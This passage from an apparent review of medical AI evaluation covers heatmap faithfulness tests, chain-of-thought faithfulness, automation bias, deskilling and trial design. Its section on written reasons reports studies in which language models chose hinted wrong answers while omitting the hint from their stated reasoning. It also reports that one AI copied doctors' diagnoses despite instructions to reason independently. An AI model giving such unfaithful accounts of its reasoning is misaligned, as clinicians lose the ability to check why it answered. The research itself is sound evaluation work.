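To test plausibility, an expert marks the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the tester measures how much of the highlighting falls inside it. ECGs suit this test because guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat to examine for each condition. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, used it to compare 13 attribution methods:

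1. They trained four networks on PTB-XL, one for each of four heart conditions.
2. They selected test recordings in which the network had correctly found the condition, cut two heartbeats from each, and rescaled every beat to 500 time points.
3. They applied all 13 methods to the same network and recordings.
4. They calculated coverage, the share of all positive relevance that fell within the part of the beat specified by the guidelines. Two cardiologists had set its boundaries.

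In atrioventricular block, where the signal from the upper to the lower chambers is delayed, the decisive part of the ECG is the PR interval before the QRS complex. In myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, it is the ST segment just after the QRS complex. Both parts are nearly flat. In right and left bundle branch block, the decisive part is the tall QRS complex.

A large region catches more highlighting by chance than a small one, so the researchers corrected for this:

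normalised coverage = (coverage − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 means the highlighting is no better than random, and 100% means it is all in the right place. For ischaemia, the right place is the ST segment, where random highlighting puts 38.1% of the relevance. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's score back through the network layer by layer, put only 4.6% there. Its score was therefore (0.046 − 0.381) / (1 − 0.381), or about −54%, close to the lowest possible score of −62%. A variant that uses only the sign of the signal, not its height, put 63.8% of the relevance on the ST segment and scored 41.5%.

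The table gives normalised coverage for five of the methods. The last row uses the height of the ECG as the heatmap, without any model.

| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, sign-adjusted | 57% | 42% | 81% | 64% |
| Gradient × input | 35% | 16% | 85% | 79% |
| Gradient | 45% | −9% | 53% | 55% |
| Integrated Gradients | −9% | −15% | 94% | 72% |
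| LRP | 25% | −54% | 96% | 91% |
| Raw ECG, no model | −33% | −5% | 42% | 22% |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance for at least one condition. A developer who tested LRP only on bundle branch blocks would think it excellent. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank the methods by their worst condition, which makes sense because a hospital would use the same method whatever condition a patient has.

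Several methods fail on ischaemia because they in effect multiply the gradient by the height of the signal. Suppose a model is eight times as sensitive to the ST segment as to the tallest peak, with gradients of 0.8 and 0.1. If the signal is 0.05 millivolts high in the ST segment and 1.5 millivolts at the peak, the products are 0.04 and 0.15, so the peak gets almost four times as much relevance. The sign adjustment replaces each height with +1 or −1, which restores the ratio of eight to one.

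The multiplication may not be a mistake, though. In a linear model, the gradient at a point times the input there is exactly what that point adds to the score, whereas the gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to a change there. Gumpfer and colleagues treat a strong correlation with signal height as a sign that a method is poorly adapted to ECGs. That seems right for a cardiologist who wants to know where to look, but the correlation doesn't prove that the method misdescribes the model.

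Gumpfer and colleagues say that coverage measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and that they ran no test of faithfulness. They claim only that when two methods disagree about the same network and the same recordings, they can't both be tracking the network equally well. The comparison can't show which one tracks it better. A good coverage score can mean little, since the raw ECG, which contains no information about any model, scored 42% for right bundle branch block, better than three of the 13 real methods.

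The study also has narrower limits. It gives a method full credit for highlighting the right moment in the wrong lead, it leaves out every case the networks got wrong, and all four networks have the same design.

### Removing what the heatmap marks

To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, testers have to change something, such as the image, and observe the effect. In a deletion test, they divide the image into patches and remove them in order, starting with those the explanation highlights most, while recording the model's confidence. If those patches drove the output, confidence should fall quickly, so a lower average confidence over the whole sequence suggests a more faithful explanation. In an insertion test, they start with an empty image and restore the most highlighted patches first. Confidence should then rise quickly if the explanation is faithful.

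The result of a deletion test depends on how parts of the image are removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They painted patches black or white, filled them with the darkest value in the scan, or made the network skip them. The table gives average confidence for two of these options.

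| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the removed patches were replaced with black, the three heatmap methods looked hardly better than random removal, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse. This was probably because the black was darker than anything in the test scans, so it disrupted the network wherever it appeared. When the network skipped the patches instead, all three methods clearly beat random removal. A tester who used only black patches might have rejected a useful method.

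Poolpol and colleagues prefer skipping, but this works only for transformers, which are networks that process an image as a set of patches. Their network was also right only 57% of the time. They rightly argue that an explanation should describe a weak model as faithfully as a strong one, but accept that the methods may rank differently for a better model.

Deletion is even harder to use with ECGs. Gumpfer and colleagues avoided it because cutting out part of a heartbeat leaves a trace unlike the ones the model learned from. If the model's confidence then drops, the strange shape may be the cause rather than the missing evidence.

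### Randomising the weights

Some explanation methods produce a convincing picture that has little to do with the model. An edge detector, for instance, outlines the organs in a scan whatever the network has learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a check for this that Adebayo and colleagues proposed. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compares the heatmap with the original after each stage. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.

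Passing this check proves less than failing it, because a pass shows only that the heatmaps depend on the model's weights. A method could pass and still give too much relevance to the tallest peak in an ECG. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* found that its heatmaps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that they show what the model uses, but the change alone doesn't establish that.

### Is the heatmap wrong, or the model?

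When a heatmap misses a tumour, either the attribution method has failed or the model didn't use the tumour. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) combined several tests to tell these two cases apart. It covers 1,345 mammogram images with cancer, three networks and three attribution methods. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, and can hide them.

For one of the methods, Grad-CAM, the brightest point of the heatmap fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of images of other breasts. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since a random point would land that close slightly more often in dense breasts. Much of the gap came from the type of cancer. Heatmaps locate calcifications (tiny specks of calcium) less well than solid lumps, and 59% of the cancers in dense breasts appeared as calcifications, compared with 32%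 in other breasts. After adjustment for this and other differences, the gap was about 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant once Jaheen allowed for the number of tests.

Jaheen then tested the networks themselves by filling in the cancer with the surrounding texture and measuring how far the score fell, compared with filling in similar areas elsewhere. In dense breasts, the networks relied less on the cancer and were less accurate, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.82 in other breasts. So the worse heatmaps partly reflected a real weakness in the networks, which a method that always highlighted the cancer would have hidden. When Jaheen gave the networks random weights, the difference between dense and other breasts disappeared, which also suggests that the difference came partly from what the networks had learned.

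The evidence comes from one collection of digitised film, and every image contains a cancer that a radiologist had found. The networks may behave differently on cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

### Written reasons

Language models can write a fluent account of an X-ray without using it. *CheXthought* (2026) sets out four tests for this. Testers ask for step-by-step reasoning without an image, hide part of the image, blur it or lower its resolution, or present a patient's series of X-rays in reverse or random order. If a model describes the same recovery regardless of the order of the X-rays, its account of the change can't be based on them.

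When a model explains its answer to a written question, testers can remove the words that the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. Each model had to quote the words in the question that it relied on for each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

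Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the stated reasons did not drive the answers. Another explanation is that an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that uses all of them can lose one and still answer correctly. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons matter.

Removing the quotations did more harm than good overall, lowering average accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points for all three models. The paper also reports that removals helped more often than they harmed, but this is misleading because the rate of harm is a share of the questions the model first got right, while the rate of help is a share of those it got wrong. ChatGPT-5 got 92 right, so its rate of help is based on only eight questions.

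Another test adds a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a hint that option B is correct. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), when a model switches to the hinted answer, testers usually count its reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't. When Afolabi and colleagues hinted at a wrong answer, the three models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models almost never did.

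Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can mention misleading information that the answer leaves out. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, planted misleading cues in 1,153 medical questions and checked the traces and the visible answers separately. Depending on the model and the cue, 2% to 19% of the traces left out the cue, compared with 10% to 93% of the answers. When the cue asserted a wrong answer and the visible answer didn't mention the cue, the model had still chosen the asserted option in 61% to 88% of cases. Clinicians often see only the answer, because the companies behind the most capable models withhold the full trace.

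*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the usual scoring, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point, because a model might use the hint to choose between two diagnoses and then truthfully list the symptoms it also considered. The test detects omissions rather than false reasons, but an omission can matter just as much to a doctor. If a mistaken diagnosis in the referral letter decided the answer, a true list of symptoms would make the answer look better supported than it is.

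### Evidence that someone can check

A clinician can use a written explanation without knowing whether it is faithful to the model, if the evidence in it can be checked. In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) tested this on ECG reports that language models wrote using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up reference material and adds it to the model's instructions. Their reference library had 47 diagnostic criteria, but only 14, such as a QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds, could be checked numerically. The other 33 included potassium levels, the result of a blood test for heart damage, and the speed of the ECG paper.

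The software retrieved three criteria for each patient by matching keywords. In 46.8% of 1,083 reports, GPT-4.1-mini applied at least one criterion that had no numerical check or that the patient's measurements contradicted. A simple rule then removed every such use.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn because there was no numerical check | 639 | 880 |
| Withdrawn because the measurements contradicted it | 8 | 211 |
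| Contradicted uses that a second measuring program also rejected | 7 | 203 |
| Uses supported by the second program that the rule kept | 268 of 269 | 274 of 282 |

The second program played no part in the rule, so its agreement is good evidence that the rule removes the right claims. Of the two models, GPT-4.1-mini mostly cited criteria that nobody could check against the ECG, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, also often cited criteria that the patient didn't meet.

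The 46.8% figure is weak evidence about ordinary hospital software, because Irankhah and colleagues deliberately built a library that would expose these failures. When they limited the library to the 14 checkable criteria, the figure fell to 13.8%, and when they also required the model to identify the criterion it had retrieved, to 3.0%. Choosing the reference material carefully therefore prevents most of the problem before any checking starts.

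A report that passes every check can still contain a wrong diagnosis, because the rule removes unsupported criteria but doesn't change the diagnoses. By the study's main measure, 10.1% of the reports named a diagnosis that was missing from the expert labels, both before and after the rule was applied. That measure missed many diagnoses, and the figure was 23.0% by a broader one. Confirming a measurement also doesn't show that the model used it. If a report cites a QRS complex of 130 milliseconds, the check can confirm the number, but the model may have reached its diagnosis in some other way.

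Developers can also train models to write reports of this kind. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that existing language models often invent findings when they interpret ECGs. To train their own model, they used software to measure features such as intervals and wave heights, then had another language model write 30,000 example reports from these measurements and a textbook's thresholds. In further training, they rewarded the model for citing the expected evidence at each step. This should make its reports easier to check, but it also rewards the model for giving plausible reasons, whether or not those reasons led to its diagnosis.

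### The dispute over explainability

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations can't justify decisions about individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. The ECG study supports the first claim. For the same ischaemic patients and the same network, one version of LRP highlighted the ST segment and the other avoided it. A cardiologist who saw only one of the heatmaps couldn't tell whether to believe it. Whether heatmaps improve clinicians' decisions is a separate question.

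However, validating a model at another hospital can fail to reveal some shortcuts, such as reliance on chest drains. A heatmap can make testers suspect a shortcut they would otherwise have missed.

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues for models designed so that people can understand them. If an explanation matched a complex model exactly, it would be as complex as the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The stroke points score described earlier doesn't have this problem, because the sum is both the model and the explanation. Rudin also argues that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful values such as age and blood pressure.

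Diagnoses from images are harder to explain, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. One answer is a concept model, which first scores named signs and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that such a model graded arthritis in knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary network. If the model's score for joint space narrowing is wrong, a doctor can correct it and see the grade change. But only the second stage is transparent, since a neural network still produces the scores. The approach also needs a list of known signs, which may not exist for tasks such as predicting atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm.

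Prototype models compare parts of an image with stored examples and base the diagnosis on the similarity. This comparison does determine the diagnosis, but the model may not measure similarity as a person would. Using bird photographs, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that barely visible changes altered which parts the model treated as alike. A doctor who reads "similar to this earlier tumour" might assume the match was based on shape or texture when it was based on image compression. Gumpfer and colleagues suggest prototype methods as a next step for ECGs but didn't test them.

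Other researchers use explanations to audit a model rather than to justify its decisions, as DeGrave and colleagues did with heatmaps for the COVID-19 models described earlier. Explanations can meet a lower standard in an audit, because a heatmap only has to suggest a fault, such as reliance on lettering in the X-ray, that a stress test can confirm. Without such a test, the audit is inconclusive. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that if every explanation method highlights a region that the guidelines don't mention, the model may be using a shortcut or the methods may share a bias.

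Auditing seems to be the best-supported use of current heatmaps, because a misleading heatmap then wastes some of the tester's time but doesn't affect a patient's treatment. A suspicious heatmap is a good reason to investigate the model, but a normal-looking one shouldn't count towards approving it, since a method that ignores the model can also produce one.

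## Testing clinicians and the system together

Most diagnostic AI advises a clinician, who then decides. The clinician's accuracy after seeing the advice therefore matters most to patients, and testers can't work it out from how well the clinician and the AI do separately.

### Why the pair needs its own test

The accuracy of the pair depends on what the clinician does with good and bad advice:

accuracy of the pair = a × f + (1 − a) × r

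Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, f is how often the clinician's final answer is right in those cases, and r is how often it is right when the AI is wrong.

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone in 80%. If the doctor gives the right answer in 95% of the cases the AI gets right (f) and 60% of the cases it gets wrong (r), the pair is right in 91.5% of cases, better than either alone. If r is only 20%, the pair is right in 87.5%, and the hospital would do better to use the AI without the doctor. Testers can't infer r from the doctor's unaided score, because seeing a wrong answer can change the doctor's mind. Five radiology societies write in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies question the idea that the human and the AI will catch each other's errors.

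### Giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose

To measure f and r, investigators have clinicians judge cases without advice, with correct advice and with deliberately wrong advice. They assign the advice at random so that the wrong advice doesn't all fall on the hardest cases. Then they count the errors the advice corrected and those it introduced. Here is an invented result for 200 cases.

| | Right alone | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right with advice |
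|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, 100 cases | 75 | 17 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong advice, 100 cases | 75 | 3 | 23 | 55 |

In this sample the advice does slightly more harm than good, but only because half of it is wrong. If the real system is wrong in 10% of cases, the clinicians would get 86.5% of cases right (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 55), compared with 75% alone. This assumes they treat advice the same way when errors are rare. They may check it less after seeing the system get hundreds of cases right, so the true figure could be lower.

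The unaided answers also matter for scoring. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That can overstate the effect, since a resident might have made the same mistake alone. In the table, clinicians made 45 errors with wrong advice, but they had already made 22 of them before seeing the advice.

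Investigators can also use a real system's mistakes. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial in which 22 physicians read 16 written cases, half of them with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI. The list included the right diagnosis for eight cases and omitted it for the other eight. Using real mistakes is more realistic than inventing them, but cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for doctors too. Comparison with the physicians who read the same cases without the list shows how much of the error comes from the case itself.

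Another option is to ask clinicians for an answer just before and just after they see the advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) used this design with 20 chest X-rays, but it asked doctors first whether the patient had a collapsed lung and then whether they would order a CT scan, so the answers don't directly show how many diagnoses changed. People who have just given an answer may also be reluctant to change it, which makes this a poor test of software that displays its advice from the start.

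### Biased advice and heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model, using deliberately wrong advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

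The biased models used shortcuts. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with it.

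| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). That difference could be due to chance, though the study doesn't rule out some benefit. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse than with no AI.

These heatmaps pointed to the fault, but faithfulness alone wasn't enough. A clinician still had to recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant, guess that the model was using age, and discount the prediction.

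The harm from biased advice was about four times the benefit from standard advice. By these figures, AI without heatmaps lowers accuracy overall once more than about 20% of its predictions come from a bias like this (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). A hospital with many patients over 80 could easily reach that share with the pneumonia model.

### Automation bias in radiology

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one has better evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

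| Radiologists | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures don't apply directly to practice. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of these errors they would have made without one.

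In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers judged 60 mammography cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked around slightly less in these cases when using the AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

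False marks had the opposite effect. In the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One reason may be that the software shows a score with each mark, and a low score might have reassured readers. In one healthy case, the marks had scores of 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

False marks can do harm, though. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries, on brain scans. When the AI marked something that wasn't an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without AI. A missed cancer leaves no mark to check, so testers should report results for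 false marks and for missed disease separately, since an average of the two could hide a serious loss of sensitivity.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use AI regularly might also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that started using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. After that, colonoscopies were done with or without AI depending on the date. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one growth that could become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

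This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so it is unclear whether the doctors missed anything dangerous.

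The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. The larger fall could also be due to chance, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period tends to have a lower one in the next.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase, the before-to-after change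 was close to zero. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their study also can't exclude a moderate lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in Poland.

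If the Polish result is right, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI may overstate its benefit, because using AI may make the doctors worse when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, and says the possibility is hard to support without examining how each trial was designed. A cleaner test would give AI to randomly chosen centres a year before the others and compare how doctors at all the centres perform without it.

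### Doctors with chatbots

Doctors can get too little benefit from a language model's good advice. In a Stanford-led randomised trial of 50 physicians, published in October 2024, access to a chatbot didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that the chatbot alone was more accurate than the physicians, including those who could use it. Those with access must have rejected some of its correct answers or never obtained them.

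Later work by the same group had better results. In a study in *Nature Medicine*, 92 doctors made decisions about the care of five patients, such as whether to biopsy a lung mass immediately. The half with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, which did better than the doctors with only the internet and reference works. In a 2026 study of 70 physicians, the physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration, while the AI alone averaged 87%.

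Matching the chatbot is a gain for the doctors, but it doesn't show that they added anything, because doctors who copied its answers would match it too. To show that doctors are a useful check, a study needs to count how often they correct the chatbot's mistakes. Both studies also used written cases, in which someone has already collected the relevant facts.

In the ALLIANCE trial (Kremer and colleagues, 2026 preprint), AI saved physicians time but did not improve their accuracy more than other resources did. The trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that can be sold in the EU as a diagnostic aid, with 82 physicians and three difficult rheumatology cases. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with other resources. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah,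 the control group could use any resource except language models.

The physicians with AI took 94 seconds per case, and those without it took 206. But MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) adds that the AI alone was also right 33.3% of the time, and that the researchers saw signs of substantial over-reliance. With the AI, the physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. Saving nearly two minutes per case is useful if the doctors still check the AI's answer, but dangerous if they don't. Three cases are too few to show how the software would perform in other diseases.

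*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of physicians working with language models and found a benefit of 0.20 in Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports an update with 42 studies and a g of 0.22 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27). If physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, this is a gain of about 3 points. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings, and the benefit varied considerably between them, so a hospital can't assume it will get the average benefit.

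### Whether a human check is a safeguard

The evidence suggests that clinicians checking the output, which developers and hospitals often cite in answer to worries about AI errors, is a weak safeguard unless someone has measured how well the checking works. If an AI suggested the wrong category for 50 of 1,000 mammograms, then at the rates Dratsch and colleagues found, very experienced radiologists would still rate about 23 of the 50 correctly, and inexperienced ones about 10.

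Checking the AI's marks can add to the time a reading takes. In the July 2026 mammography study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks. Some of the difference may be because images with many marks are harder to read. If the marks caused all of it, they would add two and a half hours of work for every 1,000 such mammograms. A vendor could reduce missed cancers by having the software mark more areas, but radiologists would then have more marks to check.

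Clinicians also need information that the AI's output doesn't contain, such as the full image or, for a sepsis score, an examination of the patient. They would probably also benefit from knowing where the system tends to fail. "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" is much easier to act on than a heatmap of bone density, although Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a warning.

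The 2026 Stanford-led study compared doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, which might keep their judgement independent, with doctors who saw it first. Overall scores did not differ significantly (82% answering first, 85% seeing the AI's opinion first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors did 8.9% better when they saw the AI's opinion first. When they answered first, their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

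Seeing the doctor's diagnoses first also influenced the AI. Its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first, even though it had been instructed to reason independently. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore a poor source of a second opinion, and the software should produce its own assessment before it receives the doctor's.

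Other proposals have less evidence. Dratsch suggested in RSNA News that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, and Budzyń and colleagues mention techniques that force doctors to think before they accept advice, but neither team tested these ideas in its study. A vendor that says its interface prevents over-reliance should have to show this by testing how the kind of clinicians who will use the product respond to deliberately wrong advice when they have as little time as they do at work.

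## Trials in clinical care and effects on patients

Clinicians may make better decisions with an AI system without making their patients healthier, because some patients would have recovered anyway and others have diseases that treatment can't slow. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to test the system in clinical care. They usually start with a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the system's output, then let a few clinicians use it under supervision, and finally run a randomised trial.

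### Silent trials

A silent trial can reveal problems that a test on stored records misses, because those records are usually complete by the time anyone tests a model on them. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that, with live patients, data may be missing when the model needs them, and the software may be too slow or raise too many alerts to be practical.

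*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50 on live patients, no better than guessing. The developers found that the patients' ages, the format of the images and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two independent sets of live patients.

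Even after a large test on stored data, a system may need adjusting for new cases. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services. When they ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting care, the data had shifted enough that the decision threshold needed recalibrating.

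Accuracy is easier to measure while the model's output is hidden from clinicians. Once clinicians act on alerts, they change the outcomes used to score the model, a problem that *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls a feedback loop. For example, if a doctor treats a patient early because of a correct sepsis alert, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert looks like a false alarm.

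A silent trial can't show whether the system helps anyone, because nobody is using the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly establish savings in pathologists' workload or reporting time.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found no clear guidelines for these trials and huge variation in their methods. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers AI that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. The silent evaluations it describes lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months, which is short enough to miss a winter flu season.

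Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem, because a hidden warning might have helped the patient. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses this problem. Hiding warnings seems acceptable at first, when nobody knows whether they are reliable. The kidney model's original predictions, for example, would only have misled doctors. Hiding warnings is harder to justify once the system has done well on live patients for months.

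### Small supervised studies

Next, a few clinicians use the system while researchers watch for problems. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, covers the setting, the users, how they interact with the system, how it fits into their work, and safety issues. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds that researchers should examine automation bias and how often clinicians override the system.

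Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied a language model that assists staff at Penda Health, a private clinic network in Kenya. They analysed usage data from eight months of consultations in 2024 and collected the views of 42 staff members. A study like this can show that clinicians ignore an alert or find it confusing, so the developer can fix the problem before a large trial.

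Small studies are poor at detecting rare harms. If none of 300 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether patients did better because of the system or because, for instance, the clinic hired more staff.

### Choosing whom to randomise

A randomised trial allows a fair comparison by using chance to decide who gets the system. The SPIRIT-AI guideline covers the protocols for such trials, and the CONSORT-AI guideline covers the reports. Under both, researchers should specify the AI, its inputs, how clinicians use it, and how the trial handles errors and software updates.

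Randomising patients is the most efficient design, and it suits software that staff can switch on for one scan and off for the next. However, using the AI can change how clinicians perform without it, which biases the comparison. If a radiologist learns from the AI to notice a faint pattern, she will also notice it in control patients, and the trial will understate the AI's benefit. The trial will overstate the benefit if she instead loses skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested can happen.

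Randomising clinicians avoids this, because each works either with the system or without it. But those without it may still learn from colleagues who use it. Suppose a system cuts treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%, and the control group gains a quarter of that benefit. The control group's failure rate then falls to 1.9%, and the trial needs about 1.8 times as many patients to detect the smaller difference.

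Randomising whole clinics keeps the groups more separate but leaves fewer units to compare. With only eight clinics in each group, one with unusually ill patients can distort the result. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the clinics eventually get the system, starting at randomly assigned times. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with this design in four stroke centres.

Trials that randomise clinicians or clinics also need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The required number is multiplied by

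design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar their results are. At 90 patients each, an ICC of just 0.0056 raises the required number by half.

### MASAI and interval cancers

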